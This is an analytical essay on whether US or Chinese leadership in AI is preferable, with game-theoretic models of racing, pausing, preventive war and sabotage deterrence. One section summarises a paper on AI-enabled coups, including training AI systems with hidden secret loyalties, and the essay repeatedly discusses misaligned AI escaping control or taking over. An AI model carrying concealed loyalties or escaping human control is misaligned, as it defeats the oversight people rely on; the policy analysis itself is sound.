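The best argument for preferring American leadership is that democracies are better at correcting their mistakes. People in the past were confident about moral beliefs that now seem appalling, and people today are probably wrong about something equally important, perhaps the treatment of animals or of conscious AI systems. Elections, courts and a free press help critics change a country's views. A contributor to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* points out that American voters could change direction several times while AI was transforming the economy, whereas China might not get the chance.

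This advantage matters more the longer an outcome lasts, but a democracy has it only while it stays open to change. If an American government used AI to make its present values permanent, it would remove the best reason for wanting the United States to lead.

Free speech also matters for safety. In the LessWrong discussion, one person argues that censorship would make the world less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions in Chinese AI development, and cites the suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. Another replies that the top laboratories in both countries publish little. American companies keep many secrets, but an American employee who reveals a danger can talk to newspapers and appeal to the courts.

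The CCP's treatment of minorities counts heavily against it. Anthropic cites the facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications that Chinese security agencies use in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs. The treatment of the Uyghurs is also evidence about how the CCP would treat any group it found inconvenient, and some of those groups could be enormous. It is therefore relevant to the long run even though, as utilitarians sometimes point out, the persecution of particular groups today would be a tiny part of a future containing trillions of people.

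In broadly utilitarian terms, a China-led future might still be fairly good. A government with superintelligence could make its people rich and healthy. It might also let them speak more freely once it no longer feared revolution, though this is doubtful because secure autocracies have rarely done so. A more common utilitarian worry is that a comfortable future could miss most of the value that was possible, because the best futures would depend on moral discoveries that a single ruling party would never allow. This worry also applies to the United States, which has been slow to extend moral concern to farm animals and could entrench an oligarchy of its own.

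People who prefer China usually cite competence and equality. *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* (Shen and Kessler, 2024), a report for the American think tank Third Way, notes that China's poverty rate fell from nearly 90 per cent in 1981 to under 4 per cent in 2016. It also cites a 2022 survey in which 91 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trusted their government, against 37 per cent of Americans, although people in a country that punishes dissent may not answer freely. The Chinese government also began a campaign against the country's technology companies in 2020 that reduced their value by $1.1 trillion.

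One contributor to the LessWrong discussion expects China to share the wealth from AI more fairly than the United States would, because the Chinese government controls its capitalists, while American productivity gains have gone mostly to the rich. Another responds that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers investment in industry to handouts for consumers. Neither country's past policy is a good guide to what it would do if AI made it many times richer.

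The evidence on caution about AI is mixed too. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But a party determined to stay in power has a strong motive to stop anyone from building an AI it can't control. That motive helps only if the party recognises the danger and its officials report bad news.

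Some critics think all of these comparisons give too much weight to domestic politics. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that foreigners should ask whether a country is aggressive, since a government can be autocratic at home without threatening anyone abroad. That test counts against the United States, which has invaded Afghanistan and Iraq since China last fought a major war, its 1979 invasion of Vietnam. But China refuses to rule out taking Taiwan by force, and a country's behaviour while it was weaker may not predict what it would do with overwhelming power.

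Chinese philosophers have proposed other standards. Zhao Tingyang has revived the ancient idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", and argues for a political order that starts from the whole world and treats nobody as an outsider. By that standard, a world in which any one nation imposed its will on the others would be a failure. Bai Tongdong argues in *Against Political Equality* (2019) that elections neglect people who can't vote, including foreigners and future generations. He would balance an elected chamber with one whose members were chosen on merit, and he would keep the rule of law and basic liberties. His criticism of democracy is especially strong for decisions about the next thousand years, since almost everyone affected will be unable to vote on them. The CCP's system lacks the elected chamber and the liberties he calls for, so his argument is not a defence of it.

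On balance, the American system looks better for the long run, mainly because it is easier to correct. But "the United States" in these arguments means whichever government holds office when AI becomes powerful enough to matter. Amodei acknowledges that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. Further erosion would weaken the case for American leadership.

### Small groups and whole countries

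Some people think the main danger is that a few people in either country could use AI to take power for themselves, and that comparing the countries misses this. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). If AI lets an army or government operate with fewer people, fewer have to join a coup for it to succeed.

"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" describes three ways in which a president, general or company executive could seize power. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could train AI systems to have secret loyalties, which would stay hidden until the systems were running much of the government or army. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan and carry out a takeover.

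All three are possible in a democracy. Companies in the leading country would have the best AI first, so a large American lead might make a coup easiest in the United States. Amodei, who shares part of this fear, worries about having too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army, and suggests giving branches of government other than the executive a role in overseeing it.

If these arguments are right, whether power is concentrated or dispersed matters more than which country leads. An American dictator with superintelligence might be no better than a Chinese one, and a world in which several governments, companies and courts could restrain one another might be better than either. It would still matter which country led, because American courts, states and elections are obstacles to a coup, and China mostly lacks such obstacles. But a policy that lengthened the American lead by putting all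 the best AI in one secret government project could remove some of them.

### Leadership against loss of control

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the plan for a dominant democratic coalition is wrong whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He thinks it is against America's own interests, because nobody knows how to control the AI that the winner would build. Most people are less certain, and for them, whether to support the plan depends on how much worse a China-led future would be.

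The following numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured them. Suppose an American-led future is worth 1 and a future in which humans lose control of AI is worth 0. If the United States shows restraint, the risk of losing control is 10 per cent. If humans keep control, there is a 70 per cent chance that the United States leads and a 30 per cent chance that China does. If the United States races instead, the risk of losing control rises to 15 per cent, but its chance of leading if humans keep control rises to 80 per cent.

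If a China-led future is worth 0.6, restraint is worth 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.792 and racing is worth 0.85 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.782, so restraint is slightly better. If a China-led future is worth only 0.2, racing is better.

| Value of a China-led future | Restraint | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.792 | 0.782 |
| 0.5 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| 0.2 | 0.684 | 0.714 |

With these probabilities, the two policies are equally good if a China-led future is worth half as much as an American-led one. Someone who thinks most of the future's value lies in ordinary good lives might put the fraction well above half, while someone who expects a permanent surveillance state might put it near zero or even below zero.

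The result is just as sensitive to the risks. Suppose a China-led future is worth 0.6 and racing raises the risk of losing control to 13 per cent instead of 15. Racing is then worth 0.800, slightly more than restraint. No one can estimate these risks to within two percentage points, so the calculation can't show which option is better when their values are so close.

The example also leaves out coups. Suppose a dictatorship that seized power in a United States leading in AI would be worth 0.2, the same as a China-led future. If racing made such a coup between five and six percentage points more likely, its whole advantage in the bottom row would disappear. One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that using AI to seize power would make it easier for a misaligned AI, one with goals of its own, to take over instead, because the people attempting the coup would have to trust the AI to carry it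 out and would have few humans to oversee it.

The calculation also leaves out war and any future in which the two countries share power or agree on common rules. An agreement that lowered the risk of losing control to 5 per cent without changing who led would be worth 0.836 if a China-led future were worth 0.6, and 0.722 if it were worth 0.2. In both cases it would be better than either racing or restraint, provided that both countries kept to it.

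Finally, the example assumes that a better chance of leading always comes with a higher risk of losing control. Anthropic disagrees, because it expects a large lead to give American companies time to be careful. If export controls raised the chance of an American lead to 80 per cent and left the risk of losing control at 10 per cent, they would be worth 0.828 or 0.756, depending on the value given to a China-led future. In either case they would beat both racing and restraint. But the leader would have to use its extra months for safety rather than to get further ahead.

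## Formal models of racing, pausing and war

The comparison of restraint with racing treated China's behaviour as fixed. But Chinese leaders face the same choice, and each country's best choice may depend on what it expects the other to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. Its main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

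### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later writers on AI races start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI doesn't work properly, everyone suffers a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 creates a 30 per cent risk of disaster, and the losers' safety levels don't affect that risk.

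Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 minus "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, enmity is 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its rival can beat it by choosing just under 0.2. That gives the rival a nearly 20 per cent chance of success, which is better than losing. So the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where the rival could overtake it only by taking no precautions, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Two equally capable teams would take no precautions, which supports Anthropic's premise that a close race is more dangerous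 than a large lead.

The next table applies the model's formulas to a case in which capability varies over a range twice as wide as safety does.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
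| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity never raises the risk, and having fewer teams usually reduces it. Surprisingly, information is dangerous, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell when a small cut in safety would decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a team may not know its own capability, since an AI company can know exactly what staff and money it has without knowing how hard the problem is.

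However, extra teams can make the race safer when cutting corners brings little advantage and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. When enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but governments could hardly arrange such ignorance, and the secrecy it would take makes trust harder to build.

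### When a pause is in a country's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe, because governments rarely choose a precise level of safety on a numerical scale. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

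The choice depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap between the countries;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against a safe win worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, which makes it harder to predict who will win.

Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent if a country that raced wins and at zero if a country that paused wins. The 15 per cent is their own judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers.

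In this simplified game, the two countries are equally capable, so each has an even chance of winning if both race or neither does. If only one races, it wins 90 per cent of the time. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each country.

With W = 1, a safe loss is worth nothing. If both countries pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A country that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.765 − 0.135C. The other entries are calculated the same way.

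| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| Race | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better when 0.5 is greater than 0.765 − 0.135C, which requires C to be above 0.265/0.135, or about 2. If the rival races, pausing is better when 0.1 − 0.135C is greater than 0.425 − 0.15C, which requires C to be above 0.325/0.015, or about 22. The second threshold is so high because the rival will probably win anyway, so pausing alone reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15 per cent to 13.5 per cent.

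Countries find it much easier to pause when they fear each other's victory less. When W = 0.5, a safe loss is worth 0.5. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.75 and racing is worth 0.815 − 0.135C, so pausing is better if C is above 0.065/0.135, or about 0.5. If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.4825 − 0.135C and racing is worth 0.6375 − 0.15C, so pausing is better only if C is above 0.155/0.015, or about 10.

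C determines how much risk of catastrophe a government would accept to turn a certain defeat into a win. With W = 1, a government with C = 2 would accept a chance of up to one in three, while one with C = 22 would accept only about 4 per cent. A government with C below 2 will race whatever its rival does, and one with C above 22 will pause whatever its rival does. Between those values, the decision depends on how confident the government is that its rival will pause. At C = 3, it should pause only if it is at least 67 per cent confident. That threshold falls to 38 per cent at C = 5 and 14 per cent at C = 10.

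These results change a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example with W = 1 | Pause if the rival pauses, when C is above | Pause even if the rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| Racing brings a 5% risk | 7.9 | 75 |
| Racing brings a 30% risk | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| A lone racer wins 82% of the time | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| A lone racer wins 68% of the time | 0.8 | 2.2 |

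The bottom two rows use levels of technological uncertainty from the preprint itself. More uncertainty favours a pause, because cutting corners then gives a smaller chance of winning. In the equations, this uncertainty is only about who builds superintelligence, since somebody always does, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

The incentives change when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both countries made the same choice, and racing alone still multiplies a country's odds by nine, as it did between equals. If C is 4, the leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard does best to race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 10 per cent to 50. If C is below about 3.5, both countries race. If C is above about 4.3, both pause, and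 neither needs to trust the other, since the leader would pause whatever the laggard did and the laggard would gain nothing by racing.

This result supports the case for a large American lead, because two equal countries would need a C of 22 for a pause to be safe without trust, while these unequal ones need only about 4. But nobody knows how many months' lead would give a country a 90 per cent chance of winning.

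The case for a pause is also weaker than the paper's language suggests. In these equations, a "pause" means careful development that always succeeds. If both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence without risk and gains the winner's advantage. A real moratorium might end with the control problem unsolved, or end because one country got tired of waiting.

Roussel and colleagues also let C exceed the value of winning, which matters less than it seems, though they present it as an advance on Armstrong and colleagues. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change which choice has the higher expected utility. If we rescale them so that a catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe win 1, the model has an enmity of W/(1 + C), so greater dread of catastrophe is mathematically equivalent to caring less about who wins. The new outcomes come from the all-or-nothing choice between racing and pausing.

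### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, describes the popular argument for racing as a dilemma of this kind. According to that argument, "if we don't build it, then they will", and that would be worse. In such a game, neither country could rely on the other's promise to stop, because each would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

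Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether a country gains more by accelerating alone than it loses from the added danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that gets there first receives the larger reward. If either accelerates, both suffer the same loss, which represents accidents, misuse and war. Suppose the rewards are 10 and 2, and a country that accelerates alone comes first 90 per cent of the time. Accelerating against a slower rival then raises its chance of being first from 50 to 90 per cent, for an expected gain of 0.4 × (10 − 2) = 3.2. If the shared loss is less than 3.2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, neither country wants to be the one that breaks a mutual slowdown.

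Even then, both would accelerate if each expected the other to. In this model, both countries bear the full shared cost as soon as either one accelerates, so a country that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning without becoming any safer. Abraham and colleagues therefore never find a country pausing on its own, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model a sufficiently frightened country does.

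*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather stop if the other stops. In its illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so even poor monitoring could be enough to justify restraint. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

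They also explain why racing alone should be worth so little. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions that supporters of a race usually make: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this. But a system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's army if it escaped control. It would probably have to improve very fast to give one country such an advantage, which would leave little time to learn to control it. Whoever commanded it at home could also overthrow the government. Supporters of racing therefore can't easily claim that superintelligence is powerful enough to justify a race without accepting that it would endanger the winner.

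This is a good reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who makes both assumptions. It is less effective against people who want a lead for ordinary commercial and military reasons. Even against Aschenbrenner it is incomplete, because Katzke and Futerman decline to say how likely loss of control is. In the worked example, if racing carried a 1 per cent risk instead of 15, pausing would be the best reply to a pause only if C were above about 43. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely can therefore accept everything they say about how bad it would be and still conclude that the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

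Formal models show how a rational country might race even when doing so is against humanity's interests. Suppose the US government thinks it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one, and a 20 per cent chance of China building one if it held back. Suppose it also considers Chinese domination just as bad as loss of control. It will build, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk. An agreement would change its mind if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent, so the agreement would not have to be certain to work.

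Monitoring does not necessarily conflict with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the two concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues studied what happens when a country learns how capable its rival is, while inspectors check whether the rival is keeping its promise. In practice the same visit might reveal both, so those designing an agreement would need to work out whether anyone could check a moratorium without giving away military secrets. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, examines how information affects races, and Abraham and colleagues cite it for the point that changing what each side knows can promote cooperation.

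Countries also make these decisions more than once. In the RAND report's repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and meanwhile both countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. The earlier numbers and a shared cost of 2 made the single-round game a prisoner's dilemma. With the same values and an even chance of AGI arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable only if a country earns at least 1.2 more per round from normal development than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 10 per cent, it needs only about 0.13 more. Cooperation is therefore much easier while both governments think AGI is a long way off, and forecasts that it will arrive by 2028 make cooperation harder whether or not they are right.

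In a repeated game, each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. This threat can deter both countries if they expect many more rounds and can detect cheating. It becomes less effective near the end, because the game is over once either country builds AGI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models risks that accumulate as development continues and concludes that this accumulation could also create conditions for cooperation.

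These results all refute the claim that racing must be in a country's interest because the other side might race, but they don't show which game the United States and China are playing. No one has measured C for either government, and the two may differ. One incautious government is enough to cause a race between equals. If C were 10 in Washington and 1 in Beijing, China would race whatever the United States did, and the best American reply in the worked example would be to race too.

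A country isn't a single player either. Roussel and colleagues note that the United States holds a presidential election every four years, and a policy that is rational for the country over decades may be bad for the party in power. Governments also have more than two options. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry and armed forces hard to cripple, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. In the models, a country that could survive second place would have a smaller W, and both thresholds would fall.

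### How war enters

None of these games lets a country attack its rival, though a losing country might well consider it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a rising state can't credibly promise how it will behave once it is stronger.

For example, suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The declining country has an even chance of winning today, so a war now is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to it. In five years its chance will be only 10 per cent, so its rival could expect 90 − 10 = 80 from fighting and would concede no more than 20 to avoid it. The rival might promise today to leave the declining country 45 for ever, which would be better for both than war. But nothing would stop the rival from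 breaking that promise in five years, so the declining country attacks now.

In this example, the declining country gains from attacking if its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Here the fall is 40 points and the combined losses are 20. This is one way to understand why nuclear weapons discourage preventive war. If each side would lose 60 in a war, their combined losses would be 120, and a country's chance of winning cannot fall by more than 100 points.

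Superintelligence could bring back the temptation to attack. If it neutralised the rival's nuclear weapons, the leading country could win without losses and would not have to concede anything. The losing government might also think its own survival was at stake. If that made the dispute worth 200, fighting now would be worth 100 − 60 = 40, even with the losses of a nuclear war, and waiting might be worth nothing. Katzke and Futerman add that the attack, which would have to come before the superintelligence was finished, could be limited to data centres and chip factories. An attacker using cyberattacks or conventional weapons might hope to lose far less than in an all-out war.

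They think a country could race without a serious risk of such an attack in only three situations. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be little reason to race. The project might be secret, but its enormous data centres and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or the rival might believe that it could still win. This last situation requires a close race, and Armstrong and colleagues found that the pressure to neglect safety is strongest in close races. A large lead eases that pressure but gives the country that is behind more reason to attack. In arguing for a lead of 12 to 24 months, Anthropic accounts for the reduced pressure on safety but not for the rival's greater incentive to attack.

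Fearon is less worried than his theory might suggest, because he doubts that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. He explains these doubts in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could even make relations between nuclear powers more stable. If Fearon is right, the shift in power will never be large enough to justify a war. But a government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have the same motive to attack as one that was right.

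During a crisis, fear of a disarming first strike, one that destroys an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them, could also lead two countries that both want peace into war. Suppose a country values peace at 0, being struck first at −100 and striking first at −60. It should strike only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60 per cent. If AI let each country find most of the other's missile launchers, and this raised the value of striking first to −20, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. Each would also know that the other's threshold had fallen, and so would have more reason to expect an attack.

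Rendall and colleagues describe how AI could make such a crisis worse. It would leave leaders less time to decide, and a country that was falling behind might hand part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a machine, as the Soviet Union came close to doing with its "dead hand" system. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had compromised its forces. But AI might reduce human misjudgement or help governments make binding commitments. Such commitments would address the cause of Fearon's problem, since a rising power that could bind itself would have no need to fear a preventive war.

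They also give reasons to doubt that China or the United States would start a preventive war. Officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither government seems likely to attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. They think the danger would be greatest if one country could see that the other's AI was already in an intelligence explosion, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan is another possible trigger, because its status is already disputed and its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

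### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country made a bid for dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if that were not enough, by striking data centres. Because each country would expect this, none would make the attempt.

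The threat of sabotage is attractive because, in the worked game, it could restrain even a government that isn't afraid of losing control of AI, which no amount of trust could do. For such a government, C is 0, meaning that a catastrophe is no worse than a safe defeat. If it races alone with a 90 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, compared with 0.5 for a mutual pause. If the threat of sabotage cut its chance of winning to below 59 per cent, pausing would be worth more than racing.

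Making the threat work is difficult. Rendall and colleagues report disagreement over whether cyberattacks could stop a determined project, and doubt that either country would bomb the other's data centres. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied to the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the dangers of AI, has asked what would have to change for the proposal to meet the usual conditions for deterrence.

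Nuclear deterrence has one large advantage over deterrence by sabotage, which is that a country retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. A saboteur has to act beforehand, against a data centre that might be training a superintelligence or running an ordinary chatbot. If it acts too early, it has attacked a nuclear power without good reason, and if it acts too late, the attack fails. A faster intelligence explosion would leave less time in between. A country that expected sabotage would also bury its data centres, spread them out or build more of them, and its rival would then need heavier weapons to make the same threat.

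Katzke and Futerman start from nearly the same premise, that a country close to superintelligence risks being attacked, and conclude that the US and China should agree not to race. Such an agreement and the threat of sabotage could also support each other, since a country would gain less from cheating if it were likely to be sabotaged when caught.

### Losing, war and loss of control

According to Rendall and colleagues, a country that enters a race to superintelligence risks losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of what it builds. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new. Rendall and colleagues think loss of control could be the worst of the three, since both countries would lose. The risks also add up. If a country had, for example, an 80 per cent chance of being first, a 90 per cent chance of avoiding war and an 85 per cent chance of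 keeping control, it would have a 61 per cent chance of avoiding all three.

A policy that lowers one of the three risks often raises another. Cutting corners on safety improves a country's chance of winning but makes it more likely to lose control of its AI. Secrecy may protect a lead from spies, but the rival must then guess how close the leader is to winning, and a frightened rival may guess wrong. An American victory would remove the risk of losing to China, but by Fearon's logic, war would be most likely in the months before that victory.

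The argument is most persuasive if China isn't yet racing to superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues believe. An American decision to race could then create the contest it was meant to win. If China were already racing, American restraint alone would not remove any of the three risks, and in the worked game only a government with a very high C would choose restraint.

Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the worked game with W = 1, an official who would accept a risk of between 10 and 30 per cent to turn defeat into victory has a C of between about 2 and 9. Even that official would rather pause than race if confident enough that the rival would pause too. The confidence needed ranges from about 17 per cent for an official who would accept a 10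 per cent risk to over 80 per cent for one who would accept 30 per cent.

Rendall and colleagues also recommend that countries share what they learn about keeping AI under control, because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. In the models, however, making a race safer can also make a pause less likely. Suppose shared research cut the risk from racing from 15 per cent to 5. If both countries were going to race anyway, this would prevent two-thirds of the expected catastrophes. But the C at which a country prefers to join a mutual pause would rise from about 2 to about 8. Two governments with a C of 5 might have agreed to pause when the risk was 15 per cent, but would now both race. They would then run a 5 per cent risk that a successful pause would have avoided.

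## What the two governments say they want

In the formal models, whether a country races depends on how much its government minds losing, how much it fears a catastrophe and what it expects its rival to do. Governments' own documents and statements are the most direct evidence on all three, though governments choose their words to serve their own interests.

The main American text is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which three of Trump's senior advisers signed in July. Chinese officials released the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) the same month at a conference in Shanghai. Beijing set out its domestic aims in the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, the AI Plus initiative of 2025 and the current five-year plan. Because these domestic documents are instructions to Chinese officials, they are better evidence of what Beijing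 intends than the governance plan, which was written for foreigners and is better evidence of how Beijing wants to be seen abroad.

### What winning means

The White House says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It also compares this race to the space race, which is odd because the race to the Moon ended with a landing, and no equivalent event would settle who has the largest ecosystem.

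The plan's introduction defines the race without mentioning AGI or superintelligence. The benefits it lists include new drugs, new materials and the deciphering of ancient scrolls. The White House wants America to have the world's most powerful AI systems, but it wants just as much for America to lead in using them, and it names slow adoption by large organisations as the present bottleneck. Its online summary of the plan adds that growth and jobs ultimately come from the uses of a technology. Apart from the word "race", these passages closely resemble Chinese policy.

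The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, came much closer to proposing a race to AGI in November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations that year, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the Pentagon to treat the project as a national priority. At least one critic called the evidence behind the proposal threadbare. Axios (2025) described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China. But the commission only advises Congress and can't set policy, so its proposal is much stronger evidence of what some influential Americans wanted than of what the government had decided.

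The commission's priorities have since changed. In August 2026 it warned that American AI companies had nearly used up the open internet as training data, while China was collecting data from factories and businesses that can't be scraped from the web. Its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, had been interviewed by Axios about the AGI project eighteen months earlier. He now described a national data strategy as the commission's most important recommendation, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has one chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, "from wafer to weights".

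Beijing also has a goal that sounds like winning, since its 2017 plan calls for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. AI Plus, however, measures success by use, and its targets are for the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and that they are not aiming at AGI.

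The five-year plan prioritises robotics, which is also a key target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, above all in semiconductors. Chan likens the chip programme to the Manhattan Project, a comparison the American commission used for AGI. It is only somewhat reassuring that Beijing's crash programme is for chips, since a government that planned to build AGI later would need the chips first.

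### Who should set the rules

The White House complains that the United Nations, the G7 and other international bodies have produced too many burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition. It wants American diplomats to use their position in these bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence", and doesn't propose to leave them. Tech Policy Press suggests that the regulations concern the administration more than the Chinese influence does. For controls on technology, the White House prefers agreements among groups of allies, so that it doesn't have to rely on treaty organisations alone.

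Trump went further in his Shenzhen speech of November 2026, opposing both "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle SI", as quoted in News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He has often warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). In the Shenzhen speech he also called the technology "almost completely good" but said that its "bad elements" needed careful management, which seems hard to reconcile with opposing any control.

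China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. It supports two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and would leave technical standards to existing organisations such as the International Telecommunication Union. In September 2026, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel and called talks with Washington an "important pathway", Yeni Şafak reported in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

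Xi has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which he promoted at a summit in South Korea in 2025. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* notes that Chinese officials have suggested basing it in Shanghai. An organisation that China designed and hosted would give Beijing more influence than it has at the UN, so the two proposals are not fully consistent.

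Each position fits the country's interests. The United States is ahead and has little to gain from rules that others write, while China gains from rules that bind the leader. We therefore can't tell from these documents whether Beijing would still favour common rules if Chinese companies took the lead. The Chinese plan also repeats that governance must respect national sovereignty, a principle Beijing could cite against any international rule on how the CCP uses AI at home.

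### What counts as safe

The American plan is more specific than the Chinese one about the worst dangers, despite its hostility to regulation. It directs government testers to check whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to look for backdoors in Chinese systems. The White House expects its adversaries to soon have models that pose the same risks as today's American ones. The plan would require laboratories with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, and it calls for more research on how to understand and control AI systems. But the tests depend on partnership with the companies, and the plan sets no level of danger at which a company would have to stop.

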